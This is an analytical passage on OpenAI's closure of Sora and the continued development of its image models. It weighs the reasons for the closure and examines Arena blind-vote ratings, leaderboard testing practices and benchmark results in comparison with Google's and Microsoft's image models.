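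That average includes both paying and non-paying users. Most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Subscribers to the Plus plan could make a limited number of 15-second clips, and those on the $200 Pro plan could make higher-resolution clips of up to 25 seconds. People with an invitation to the app could make about five ten-second videos a day for free.

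Outlook Respawn (2026) put the cost of a clip at $1.30, which fits the other figures reasonably well. At that rate, $1 million a day would pay for about 770,000 clips, or roughly one and a half for each of 500,000 users. A free user who made all five clips would cost OpenAI $6.50 a day. A Plus subscriber would use up the $20 monthly fee after about 15 clips, or one every other day, not counting the cost of answering their questions in ChatGPT.

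Willison's raccoon puzzle, made at about the largest size gpt-image-2 could produce, cost about 40 cents at OpenAI's developer prices, roughly a third of what a Sora clip cost OpenAI. Smaller or lower-quality pictures generally need fewer tokens, so most would cost a developer less.

This compares an estimated cost with a list price, which companies set partly by looking at their competitors. The true cost gap was wider than threefold if OpenAI made a profit on each picture, and narrower if it sold pictures below cost to win developers from Google. OpenAI hasn't published what either product cost to run.

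### Why images survived

A common-sense explanation is that image generation was cheaper, was built into ChatGPT and was useful at work. Each reason is partly true, but the one about cost needs the most qualification.

An image almost certainly cost OpenAI less to generate than a video clip, but people made far more images. By September 2026 they were creating more than 3 billion a week with ChatGPT and the API, according to OpenAI. Sora was reportedly losing about $7 million a week. If the average image cost OpenAI more than about a quarter of a cent, image generation cost more in total than Sora had been losing. That threshold is less than a hundredth of the list price of Willison's puzzle.

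This comparison has problems too. The 3 billion figure is from six months after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, and weekly volume may have been lower in March. Developers also paid for the images they made through the API, and some subscribers presumably paid for ChatGPT partly because of its images. But if OpenAI had only wanted to cut the visual product that used the most chips, it might well have cut image generation.

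The chips OpenAI used for image generation served many more people than those it used for Sora, because image generation was part of ChatGPT. Sora had slightly more than a million weekly users in early 2026, by a third-party estimate in Fast Company Middle East, while ChatGPT had about 900 million. Improvements to image generation reached people already using ChatGPT, but OpenAI had to persuade people to open Sora separately and keep coming back.

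OpenAI could have dealt with this by moving video into ChatGPT, as it had planned, but that would have made the compute problem much worse. If one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users had made a single clip a week, at $1.30 each, the 90 million clips would have cost $117 million a week, or nearly $17 million a day. OpenAI could have limited video to subscribers or found a cheaper way to make it. Still, the large audience that made image generation, a fairly cheap feature, more valuable to OpenAI would have made video harder to afford.

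Companies can use video too, which weakens the argument about work. Disney had planned to use Sora for marketing, special effects and previews of scenes before filming. Google sold its video model to film-makers. OpenAI could have pitched Sora as a professional tool, just as it pitched Images 2.0 as a tool for "real work".

Still, OpenAI had better evidence of demand for images than for video. In its December launch announcement, it said that companies in online retail, marketing software and creative tools were already using GPT Image 1.5. Image generation also fitted into Codex, which was central to the contest with Anthropic, because programmers building apps need icons and screen designs more often than video clips. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Tech Brew that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly be a way to bring in business customers. Image generation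 suits that role because people who learn to make birthday cards in ChatGPT can use the same skills to make sales charts at work.

Competition with Google gave OpenAI another reason to keep image generation. Gemini's audience had grown quickly after Google released the first Nano Banana, and even people who knew little about AI had come to recognize the name. Allie K. Miller, an AI adviser and investor, told Goldman about an event where the businessman Mark Cuban mentioned Nano Banana to an audience of thousands. Miller expected confusion, but the crowd nodded. If OpenAI had stopped improving its image generator, it would have given up competing with a Google feature that people already knew by name. Google was also ahead in video, but catching up there would have cost OpenAI much more.

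### Falling use, lawsuits and a separate team

Some observers thought that OpenAI closed Sora mainly because people had stopped using it. Engadget reported figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that new downloads fell 32% between November and December 2025, a time of year when most apps do well. Users were also spending less. Wallstreetcn reported that another analytics firm, Similarweb, had found that usage had largely stopped growing by the end of the year.

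The decline in use probably made Sora easier to cut once Spud needed compute. It doesn't fully explain the decision, because a shrinking app needs fewer chips, and OpenAI could have restricted Sora to paying subscribers and accepted the loss of free users. If Sora had kept growing, it would have used even more chips, but executives might have considered it worth the expense. Oreskovic similarly argued that OpenAI probably wouldn't have dropped Sora so quickly if it had expected the app to become a major product.

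Legal risk is a more serious alternative explanation. Sora had drawn complaints over deepfakes and copyrighted characters, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argued that closing it removed a category of legal risk before a stock market listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* reported, citing the *Journal*'s investigation, that some people inside OpenAI also worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. Tangermann, however, read the same investigation as showing that OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted the chips for Spud, not because of copyright claims or the size of the bills.

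Tangermann's reading fits OpenAI's behaviour better. Users can also make false photographs and copyrighted characters with an image generator, yet OpenAI released a more realistic one four weeks later. It also gave up a new deal to license characters from Disney, which would have reduced the copyright problem. The day before it announced the closure, the company published a post about safety standards for Sora. Its writers may not have known about the closure, since Reuters reported that the news surprised some of the Sora staff on Tuesday morning. Even so, OpenAI doesn't seem to have decided that the safety problems were hopeless. Legal risk probably made Sora easier to give up, especially for executives who were preparing for a listing.

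The Sora team's position inside OpenAI may also have hurt it. According to Quartz, the team belonged to the research side of the company even though it ran a consumer app. Wallstreetcn adds that it was part of the World Simulation team under Aditya Ramesh and worked apart from the researchers behind ChatGPT, who knew little about its progress. Former employees called it a "company within a company". This isolation might have left it with few allies when executives were deciding who should lose compute.

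Sora had more support a year before its closure, when executives considered video important enough to compete over. In the spring of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, tried to hire Bill Peebles, one of Sora's creators. OpenAI raised Peebles's pay to keep him and later put him in charge of training the next video model and developing the app.

Sora and image generation weren't completely separate either. OpenAI's credits for its December 2025 image model list Peebles, as "Sora Lead", and Ramesh, for World Simulation, among the project leaders. Gabriel Goh led the research and Adele Li led the product. The credits don't show how much Peebles and Ramesh contributed, but both must have had some familiarity with image generation. If senior people worked on both, OpenAI could close Sora without losing everything it had learned about making images, and it is very unlikely that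 it kept image generation only because a rival team had won an internal dispute.

Sora's separate team and falling use may have affected how executives judged it, but neither was new. Both went back months, and in mid-March OpenAI was still planning to add video to ChatGPT. The most likely reasons for the timing are the pressures that were new that month, namely the chips needed for Spud and the cost of another video model.

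### The talks to revive Sora

Peebles later left OpenAI and started a video company with Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, and Sujay Jaswa, a former Dropbox chief financial officer. The founders initially planned to train their own video models and win over film-makers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. They talked to possible investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

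In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI might bring the model back through this start-up. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活*, 2026), the founders were discussing a deal to obtain Sora, adapt it heavily and sell software or services based on it. In return, OpenAI would receive shares in the company.

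The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Companies like OpenAI usually guard their weights closely, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own. But Peebles already knew how OpenAI had built and trained Sora, so sharing the weights with his start-up would reveal less than sharing them with another company.

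If the start-up ran Sora on its own computers, the arrangement would fit the compute explanation very well, because the start-up would pay for the chips and OpenAI would still profit if professional film-makers wanted the product. The arrangement would also move at least some of the legal risk to another company, so the talks don't rule out the legal explanation. They do suggest that OpenAI thought the technology was still worth something, despite the app's small audience.

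Neither side had commented publicly when 智东西 reported the talks on 13 October, and neither appears to have announced an agreement since. Investors were becoming interested in video again. Later that month, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described a "quiet renaissance" in the field that included Katzenberg and Peebles's company.

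## Blind votes between OpenAI's and Google's image models

On Arena, a site where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them, voters clearly preferred Images 2.0 to Google's Nano Banana 2. The margin at launch was the widest Arena had ever recorded, but it halved within five weeks, probably because the first score was too high. OpenAI still led Arena's leaderboards in November, but by then Microsoft was closer behind than Google was.

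### How Arena rates image models

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a description, two models each make a picture from it, and the visitor picks the better one. DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the site's rankings, explains that Arena hides the models' names during the vote. Separate leaderboards cover editing, where the visitor uploads one or more pictures and asks for changes.

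Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model a rating and adjusts all the ratings together until they predict the recorded votes as closely as possible. Only the gap between two ratings means anything. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

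1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of the votes between them. If the gap is 100 points, the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes, and if it is 400 points, 91%.

Arena also discards votes in which a model gave away its identity and votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since February 2026 it has also filtered out vague prompts from the text-to-image leaderboard. These filters reduce the effect of cheating and careless voting. But visitors still choose their own prompts, and people who spend time comparing AI models may want different things from a picture than ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users do.

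### The record lead and how it shrank

Before Images 2.0, OpenAI and Google were almost level. They had traded first place for most of the year, and everyone else's models were rated below 1,200, according to Arena (2026). On 16 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5, its best model was rated 1,264 and Google's 1,235, according to LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). With that lead, OpenAI's model would win about 54% of votes between the two. Nano Banana 2 later put Google in front, as *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported.

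On 21 April gpt-image-2 entered the board at 1,512, which was 242 points above Nano Banana 2 at 1,270. Arena described this as the largest gap it had seen. Under the rating formula, gpt-image-2's expected win rate against Google's model was 80%. This is a prediction from the ratings, not a count of direct contests between the two models.

The change was especially notable for pictures containing text. Twelve days before the launch, Google's best model led OpenAI's by 1,292 to 1,256 on Arena's text-rendering board, and OpenAI was third. Images 2.0 then took first place in every category, according to The Next Web. Legible text had been the main attraction of Nano Banana Pro, the release that worried OpenAI in November, so this was probably the category where OpenAI most wanted to overtake Google.

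Images 2.0 had a smaller lead in editing. It scored 1,513 for changing a single picture, 125 points ahead of the next model, and 1,464 for requests that combined several pictures, 90 points ahead. These gaps correspond to win rates of about 67% and 63%. Many of the most popular consumer uses, such as turning a family photograph into a cartoon, are edits, so the 242-point figure that most of the press repeated overstates OpenAI's lead for those uses.

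It seems to have exaggerated the lead in text-to-image too. On 5 May Arena revised the model's score to reflect its "full user base". By 25 May, after 40,350 votes, gpt-image-2 scored 1,388, according to DataLearner. Nano Banana 2 had barely moved, at 1,271. The gap had shrunk to 117 points, so OpenAI's model would be expected to win about two votes in three instead of four in five.

Random variation can't explain a fall of 124 points, because the margin of error in May was only 6 points either way. More likely, the first voters were an unusual group or asked for the kinds of pictures the new model was best at. The May figure is the better estimate because it draws on a broader set of users. Even the 117-point lead in May was about four times OpenAI's lead in December.

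Blind votes on a second site, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, also showed a smaller advantage. It later scored GPT Image 2 at 1,339 and Nano Banana 2 at 1,255, an 84-point gap equivalent to a win rate of about 62%. OpenAI's older GPT Image 1.5 scored 1,265, slightly above Google's model. Voters on both sites preferred Images 2.0, but neither site's results support the launch figure of 80% as a lasting estimate.

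### Code names and private testing

The Next Web reported that Images 2.0 reached first place within 12 hours of its release, which is very quick for a reliable score. The model received an average of about 1,200 votes a day between the launch and 25 May, and half a day at that rate would have produced only about 600. Voting may have been heavier on the first day, but Arena probably also had votes from before the release.

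Arena lets companies test unreleased models anonymously. Before the launch, visitors saw image models with code names such as "maskingtape-alpha" and suspected they were OpenAI's. People on Reddit and X were already using the name "GPT-image-2", according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), and one Reddit user reported that OpenAI was testing the model with a limited audience inside ChatGPT.

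Private testing has been controversial since April 2025, when researchers led by Shivalika Singh of the AI company Cohere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Arena's rankings of chatbots, not image models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and argued that a large company could try many versions and publish only the best score. They also objected that the biggest companies received far more of Arena's voting data, which could help them train models to suit its voters. Cohere had its own models on the board, so it had an interest in the result, though the paper also had university authors.

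Arena disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that every company was free to submit more models, so it wasn't unfair if one tested more often than another. That answer is only partly convincing, since a small company may not be able to afford dozens of versions. In September 2025, Arena began labeling the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in after release. Readers who notice the label can tell that an early score may have been lucky.

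Luck can't explain much of OpenAI's lead. A model with about 2,500 votes on the May board had a margin of error of 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical models with that many votes each, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average. OpenAI's lead was ten times that, even after Arena's correction.

Training a model to suit voters can make a much bigger difference. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba did this. People scored sample pictures, and the researchers trained "reward models" to imitate those scores. They then adjusted the image generator to produce pictures that the reward models scored highly. One reward model scored pictures on whether they matched the request, another on their texture and composition, and a third on the quality of portraits, including how attractive the faces were.

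In blind votes, this raised the rating of Alibaba's generator by 78 points for new pictures, to 1,193, and by 93 points for edits, to 1,349. Some of the improvement was presumably useful to most users, who want images that follow their requests more closely. But prettier faces can also win votes, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI may well have trained Images 2.0 in a similar way, in which case part of its lead could reflect a better understanding of what people find attractive.

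### What a vote leaves out

A blind vote is a good test of which picture people like more, but it doesn't reliably show whether the picture is correct. Someone who asks for a labelled diagram of the heart may well choose the tidier one even if two of its valves are the wrong way round. Arena's results therefore can't confirm OpenAI's promise of accurate scientific diagrams.

Votes also don't measure problems that appear only over a longer job. Neurohive listed several weaknesses of the new model, including unreliable logos and a style that drifted between sessions. An Arena visitor who compares two pictures and leaves can't see this drift, but a company preparing a month of advertisements would notice it quickly.

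Voters also don't see what the images cost. For editing, Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* rated Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 slightly above GPT Image 2, at 1,135 to 1,122. Microsoft charged $38.90 per thousand images, while OpenAI charged $211 at its high quality setting, more than five times as much, and much less at its medium setting. A business that buys edits in bulk would care more about this price difference than about 13 rating points. The votes don't reward speed either, because visitors judge only the finished pictures. Nano Banana 2, for example, took four to six seconds per image.

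The two companies' entries on Arena weren't fully comparable either. Arena tested OpenAI's model as "gpt-image-2 (medium)", which most likely refers to the middle quality setting in the API. The label doesn't show whether the model reasoned first, as it does in Thinking mode. ChatGPT users may therefore have received better or worse pictures than those Arena's visitors judged. Google's entry was a version of Nano Banana 2 with web search. It is hard to tell how much these settings mattered. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's model at high quality and still found a smaller lead than Arena did, so the voters and prompts may have mattered more.

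### The ranking from May to December 2026

Google had released Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 three months apart, but it was much slower to answer Images 2.0. It added Nano Banana 2 Lite to Arena on 30 June, and Nano Banana 2.1 arrived on 6 October, five and a half months after OpenAI's launch. Meanwhile, Google was releasing video models, a field OpenAI had left. Gemini Omni Flash joined Arena's video boards in June, and updated versions followed in August and, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), in November.

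Microsoft moved faster. In June, its MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second for editing and third for text-to-image, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*. On 10 August, MAI-Image-2.6 ranked second for text-to-image, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports an improvement of 79 points overall and 91 for text rendering. Microsoft was replacing OpenAI's image models in its own products at the time, and these results suggest it didn't have to give up much quality to do so.

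OpenAI's gpt-image-2 held first place on the text-to-image board until OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September, 140 days after gpt-image-2's launch. The Rundown AI reported that the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, immediately took the top two positions, pushing gpt-image-2 to third. The new models' scores were preliminary, with about 3,000 votes each against nearly 79,000 for gpt-image-2, but Sunburst was still ahead in November.

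The table shows how each company's best model did on Arena's boards before and after the launch. Ratings can be compared within a row but not between boards.

| Date | Board | OpenAI | Google | Expected OpenAI win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | Text-to-image | 1,264 | 1,235 | 54% | LMArena |
| 25 February 2026 | Editing one image | 1,407 | 1,401 | 51% | Arena |
| 21 April 2026 | Text-to-image | 1,512 | 1,270 | 80% | Arena |
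| 25 May 2026 | Text-to-image | 1,388 | 1,271 | 66% | DataLearner |
| 16 November 2026 | Editing one image | 1,519 | 1,427 | 63% | Arena |
| 16 November 2026 | Editing several images | 1,527 | 1,432 | 63% | Arena |
| 29 November 2026 | Text-to-image, art prompts only | 1,422 | 1,274 | 70% | Arena |

OpenAI therefore kept a clear lead over Google for more than seven months, though a smaller one than the launch score suggested. Its November release, Images 2.6, didn't extend the lead. The more precise of its two versions scored 1,481 for editing one image, while Images 2.5 Sunburst had scored 1,519. Arena tested the newer model at medium quality and gave no setting for the older one, so the comparison may not be fair. OpenAI had also promised a faster model, but the votes don't measure speed.

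Nano Banana 2.1 helped Google most on the board for combining pictures, where it scored 60 points more than Nano Banana 2. That put it within 23 points of gpt-image-2, close enough to win about 47% of votes against it. It did much worse at art, ranking thirteenth behind models from Microsoft, xAI and ByteDance as well as OpenAI. Google may have decided that first place on Arena wasn't worth the compute, or it may have tried and failed to regain it. Either way, the two companies were no longer trading releases in quick succession, the pattern that had made Images 2.0 look like a direct reply to Google.

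Microsoft was the first outside company to overtake gpt-image-2, OpenAI's April model, on Arena's November boards. Its MAI-Image-2.7 was 13 points ahead for editing one image and practically level for art and for combining pictures. It cost at most half as much per image for editing and slightly less for new pictures. Microsoft had already reached first place for editing on Artificial Analysis by 4 September, according to Microsoft AI.

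Other competitors were further behind. For art prompts, xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 had 1,331 points and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had 1,307, at about half the cost per image of OpenAI's leading model. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 was the best open model (one that anyone can download and run). Arena listed it at 86% of the top score, or about 1,223 points. The gap of roughly 200 points is larger than that percentage makes it sound, because Qwen-Image-2.1 would win only about a quarter of the votes against OpenAI's best model.

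## Benchmark tests and Altman's comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-5

Researchers test whether image models produce correct pictures, not just ones people like, by giving every model the same prompts and marking the results against written criteria. Three such benchmarks compared OpenAI's image models with Google's in 2026. Images 2.0 came first in two, one on creative work and one on writing inside pictures. In the third, a collection of tasks that the best models still fail, it did slightly worse than Nano Banana 2 and much worse than the older Nano Banana Pro.

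At the launch, Altman said the new model was "like going from GPT-3 to GPT-5 all at once". The benchmarks mostly suggest that he was exaggerating, although OpenAI's progress with Chinese text was that dramatic.

### Alibaba's test of creative work

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 image models on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. The researchers work for Alibaba, which sells its own image models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 drafted the prompts, and professional artists then reviewed and rewrote them.

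An AI model called Q-Judger scored the pictures. Alibaba trained it on more than 130,000 examples that 80 art-school graduates had rated without knowing which model made them. Q-Judger checks each picture against up to 56 criteria, such as whether bodies look right, text is accurate and objects obey the laws of physics. On each criterion, a picture gets 0 points for failing, 60 for passing or 100 for excelling. The researchers averaged the points within each of five broad categories, then averaged the category scores.

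A picture that passed every criterion without excelling at any would therefore score 60. On the Chinese prompts, gpt-image-2 scored 64.69, Nano Banana 2 59.82 and Nano Banana Pro 59.45. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists similar results for the English prompts, with 65.23 for gpt-image-2, 59.59 for Nano Banana 2 and 59.33 for Nano Banana Pro.

Only 16.5 points separated the best of the 18 models from the worst, so these gaps are larger than they look. OpenAI's lead of almost five points was more than twice as large as any other gap between neighbours in the Chinese ranking. The lead was widest in "creative generation", which includes design work, storyboards and text, where gpt-image-2 beat Nano Banana 2 by 75.23 to 67.05. gpt-image-2 scored above 90 for graphic design and for game design. These scores are better evidence for OpenAI's pitch of a model for "real work" than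 reviewers' pictures of cats.

Every model did badly at anatomy. The best score was 20.9, and since a pass is worth 60 points, even the best model must have failed at least 65% of the pictures where anatomy mattered. The best score for physical logic was 31.9, which means a failure rate of at least 47%.

Alibaba had an interest in the outcome, and it built Q-Judger on one of its own language models. But its best image model came fifth, behind two from OpenAI and two from Google, so any bias in its own favour can't have been very strong. Alibaba also had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Google. Li and colleagues compared Q-Judger's ranking of the models with one by senior human reviewers and found a correlation of 0.92 for the Chinese prompts, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that Q-Judger ranks the models sensibly, but weaker evidence about the size of the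 gaps between them.

### Writing in English and Chinese

*UltraText Bench* (2026), from the research group LINs-lab, tests only the text in pictures. It has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, for things like shop signs, receipts, newspapers and forms. Each prompt gives all the text that the picture should contain. This text averages 944 characters in about seven places, and the longest is 5,230 characters.

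The researchers used Alibaba's Q-Judger again, with different criteria. It rated the text in each picture for accuracy, completeness, legibility, position, layout and how naturally it fitted the surface. Accuracy and completeness made up 60% of the final score, and legibility 30%.

OpenAI's gpt-image-2 scored 99.35 out of 100, even at its low quality setting. Nano Banana 2 scored 97.00. Of the 1,723 pictures by gpt-image-2 that Q-Judger could mark, 83.6% got full marks on all six measures. OpenAI's safety filters blocked another five.

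With both models so close to the maximum, the benchmark can barely separate them. Full marks don't guarantee clean text either. In one *UltraText Bench* example, Q-Judger gave the highest ratings to a picture of computer code whose small characters had degraded. Ten people helped check the scores, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with Q-Judger. The 99.35 is a rating, not a percentage of correct text, so it can't confirm the claim, reported at the launch, that Images 2.0 gets about 99% of text right in any language. The score is still encouraging for the two languages tested.

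The older models' results are more informative because they were further from the maximum score. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, the December model, GPT Image 1.5, scored 88.9 in English but only 27.0 in Chinese. The April model, gpt-image-2, scored 99.6 in English and 99.1 in Chinese. A restaurant in Shanghai would have struggled to make a usable menu with the December model, but could probably have printed one from the April model after a quick check.

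OpenAI's earlier weakness in Chinese doesn't seem to be an artefact of this benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that gpt-image-1 scored 0.956 out of 1 in English and 0.619 in Chinese on LongText-Bench, another test of long passages.

### Tasks that image models still fail

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tried to find tasks at which the best models fail. Hu and Zheng work at the Australian National University, and Bell works at Canva, which offers OpenAI's image models to its customers. Each of their 801 prompts includes at least one requirement that is hard to meet but can be checked, such as an exact number of objects or a compass needle that points at the setting sun.

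One prompt asks for 23 dice whose numbers add up to 131. The highest possible total is 138, so at least 16 of the dice must show a six. An image model has to find a valid combination, which is easy for a language model, and also draw it correctly.

To score the picture, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first answers a few easy questions, such as whether it contains many dice. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero. Gemini then helps to draw a box around each die, confirms that the box is in the right place and reads the number. An ordinary computer program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The researchers added these steps because AI models also make mistakes when they look at pictures. On questions that needed such markings, Gemini agreed with people 68.4% of the time without them and 91.5% with them.

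The researchers also wrote sample prompts by hand and recorded how some models did. One describes a bottle of shower gel on a counter in front of a bathroom mirror, with a bunch of keys hidden behind the bottle so that they are visible only in the mirror. The mirror must also show the back of the bottle and a clock at 11:07:47.

A model has to work out two views of the same counter. The keys should be out of sight in the direct view but visible in front of the bottle in the reflection. The clock is also reversed, so its hands should appear to show 12:52:13. The obvious mistake is to put the keys beside the bottle, where the viewer can see both them and their reflection. The image would still look like a good photograph of a bathroom, and many people in a blind vote wouldn't notice the error. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream both failed this task.

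gpt-image-2 also failed to draw exactly 37 red M&Ms on a table, but it solved a problem with three interlocking gears of 10, 20 and 40 teeth, each starting with one red tooth pointing up. When the smallest gear makes a full turn, the middle one makes half a turn and the largest a quarter, and the model put all three red teeth in the right place.

On the full benchmark, gpt-image-2 met every demand in 10.2% of the tasks, Nano Banana 2 in 12.4% and Nano Banana Pro in 23.9%. Images 2.5, OpenAI's September model, reached 14.9%, still below Nano Banana Pro, which Google had released ten months earlier.

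But the comparison is unfair to gpt-image-2. Hu and colleagues used an AI model to generate most of the tasks, and gave it examples that included many gpt-image-2 had failed. They also told it to avoid the kinds of task gpt-image-2 could solve. They then removed tasks that were too easy for a group of five models, which included gpt-image-2 and Nano Banana 2 but not Nano Banana Pro. The low scores are partly a result of this selection, and Nano Banana Pro wasn't subject to it. Images 2.5 wasn't in the group either, though it probably shares some of its predecessor's weaknesses. The benchmark is good evidence that both companies' models fail at certain kinds of task, but poor evidence that Google's are better overall.

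### Side-by-side tests by journalists

Journalists' tests are easier to picture than a benchmark score, but they use far fewer prompts. Willison gave his raccoon puzzle to several models. He couldn't find a raccoon in gpt-image-1's version. According to *gpt-image-2 Masters Hidden Details in Waldo Tests*, a summary of the experiment, Google's Nano Banana 2 put the raccoon in a booth in the middle of the scene. That followed the request but made a poor puzzle, because the raccoon was too easy to find. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 made a better puzzle at high settings, but Google's model would probably have won at the default settings.

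Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) describes four tests of Images 2.5, ranging from making a new picture to combining elements of several existing ones. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google's won all four, although the journalist, Benjamin Polge, found OpenAI's more versatile. Only OpenAI's model accepted custom proportions. Polge also found that one model could cost twice as much as the other. A business can rely more on the price difference than on the verdict about quality, which depends on the four prompts he chose.

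Polge left out Nano Banana Pro because it was slower and much more expensive than Nano Banana 2. But he thought Pro still had a slight theoretical advantage on complex prompts, which fits its result on GenOlympiad.

Four prompts are too few to show which model is better. If people preferred OpenAI's picture two times out of three, roughly the rate that Arena's ratings implied for Images 2.0 in May, OpenAI would still fail to win a majority of four prompts about 41% of the time. If the two models were equally good, one of them would win all four prompts in one test out of eight.

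The examples a company chooses for its own launch are even weaker evidence. OpenAI showed a bowl of rice with the model's name on a single grain, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop 'Renaissance'*. Hu and colleagues include almost the same request, for "GPT-IMAGE-2" on one grain in a plate of rice, among prompts that they say leading models fail, but they don't record which models failed it or how often. Both accounts could be true, because a company can generate many pictures and show the one that worked.

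### What separated GPT-3 from GPT-5

Altman made his comparison during the launch livestream, after an advertisement that likened DALL-E to cave drawings and Images 2.0 to the Renaissance. Willison reported that Altman was describing the leap from gpt-image-1 to gpt-image-2. GPT Image 1.5 came out between the two, so Altman may have been counting two rounds of improvement as one.

GPT-3 and GPT-5 are language models that OpenAI released five years apart. GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and had 175 billion parameters, according to *AI State of the Union*. It continued whatever text a developer gave it. It couldn't look at pictures or search the web, and it often got arithmetic wrong. ChatGPT followed in 2022. GPT-4 came out in 2023, reasoned better and could interpret images. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model for simple questions with a slower one that reasoned before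 answering, and it could use tools and write working software.

OpenAI released gpt-image-1 to developers in April 2025, so the image models in Altman's comparison were only a year apart. He could still be right, since image models could have improved five times as fast as language models, but there is no common scale for comparing their progress.

A score depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 got 99.35 on UltraText Bench, 64.69 on Qwen-Image-Bench and 10.2 on GenOlympiad. Hu and colleagues also mention GenExam, a benchmark with questions from subjects such as history, music and biology, on which it got 74.6. Choosing the right test could make almost any improvement look enormous or trivial. The same is true of language models, and there is no way to convert a ten-point gain on an arithmetic test into an equivalent improvement in making posters.

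Scores on older benchmarks are also so close to the maximum that even a big improvement can't add much. Scores on GenEval, which checks simple things like the number and colour of objects, rose from 0.61 out of 1 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Chen and colleagues report GenEval results only for comparison with earlier work, partly for this reason and partly because its rankings can differ a lot from people's preferences.

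Blind votes probably come closest to a shared scale for text and image models, since people can choose between two answers as well as between two pictures. Artificial Analysis' ratings imply that gpt-image-2 would win about 60% of votes against GPT Image 1.5. GPT-5 would presumably win nearly every vote against GPT-3. The win rate of gpt-image-2 against gpt-image-1 must be higher than 60%, but it would have to be much higher to match that.

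### How big the newest step was

The benchmarks do allow a more modest test of whether OpenAI improved more between GPT Image 1.5 and gpt-image-2 than between the previous two models. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row. The UltraText Bench figures for each language are averages across the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

| Benchmark | gpt-image-1 | GPT Image 1.5 | gpt-image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Source |
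|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench, Chinese | 54.07 | 59.65 | 64.69 | 59.82 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, English | 54.24 | 60.42 | 65.23 | 59.59 | Chen and colleagues |
| UltraText Bench, Chinese | 17.4 | 27.0 | 99.1 | 96.4 | *UltraText Bench* |
| UltraText Bench, English | 58.4 | 88.9 | 99.6 | 97.7 | *UltraText Bench* |
| GenOlympiad, all demands met | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 12.4 | Hu and colleagues |

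Qwen-Image-Bench covers the widest range of abilities, and its results give little support to Altman's comparison. OpenAI's scores rose slightly less with gpt-image-2 than they had with GPT Image 1.5, by 5.0 points compared with 5.6 on the Chinese prompts and by 4.8 compared with 6.2 on the English prompts. Progress slowed most in "real-world fidelity", the category for factual and physical accuracy, where the English gain fell from 7.6 points to 3.5.

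Altman's remark is more plausible if he was counting from gpt-image-1. The two steps since then added 10.6 points on the Chinese prompts, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst of the 18 models. That is a large gain for one year, but it came in two roughly equal steps, so it didn't happen "all at once".

GenOlympiad, by contrast, shows a larger second gain, of 4.2 points after a first of 0.8, though gpt-image-2 still failed about nine tasks in ten. The second gain was also larger overall on UltraText Bench, but only because of Chinese, where OpenAI gained about 10 points with GPT Image 1.5 and 72 with gpt-image-2. It had made most of its progress in English by December. A user in China or Taiwan who judged the new model by the text in its images could reasonably have found Altman's comparison fair.

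### Why the votes showed a record gap

OpenAI made only an ordinary gain on Qwen-Image-Bench, yet it opened the widest lead in Arena's history. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's gains on the benchmark are relative to its own earlier models, while the Arena record was a lead over Google. OpenAI's first gain brought it level with Google, and its second, of about the same size, put it clearly ahead because Google had hardly improved. Nano Banana 2 scored only 0.4 points more than Nano Banana Pro on the Chinese prompts, which isn't surprising because Google had designed it to offer the Pro model's abilities at higher speed.

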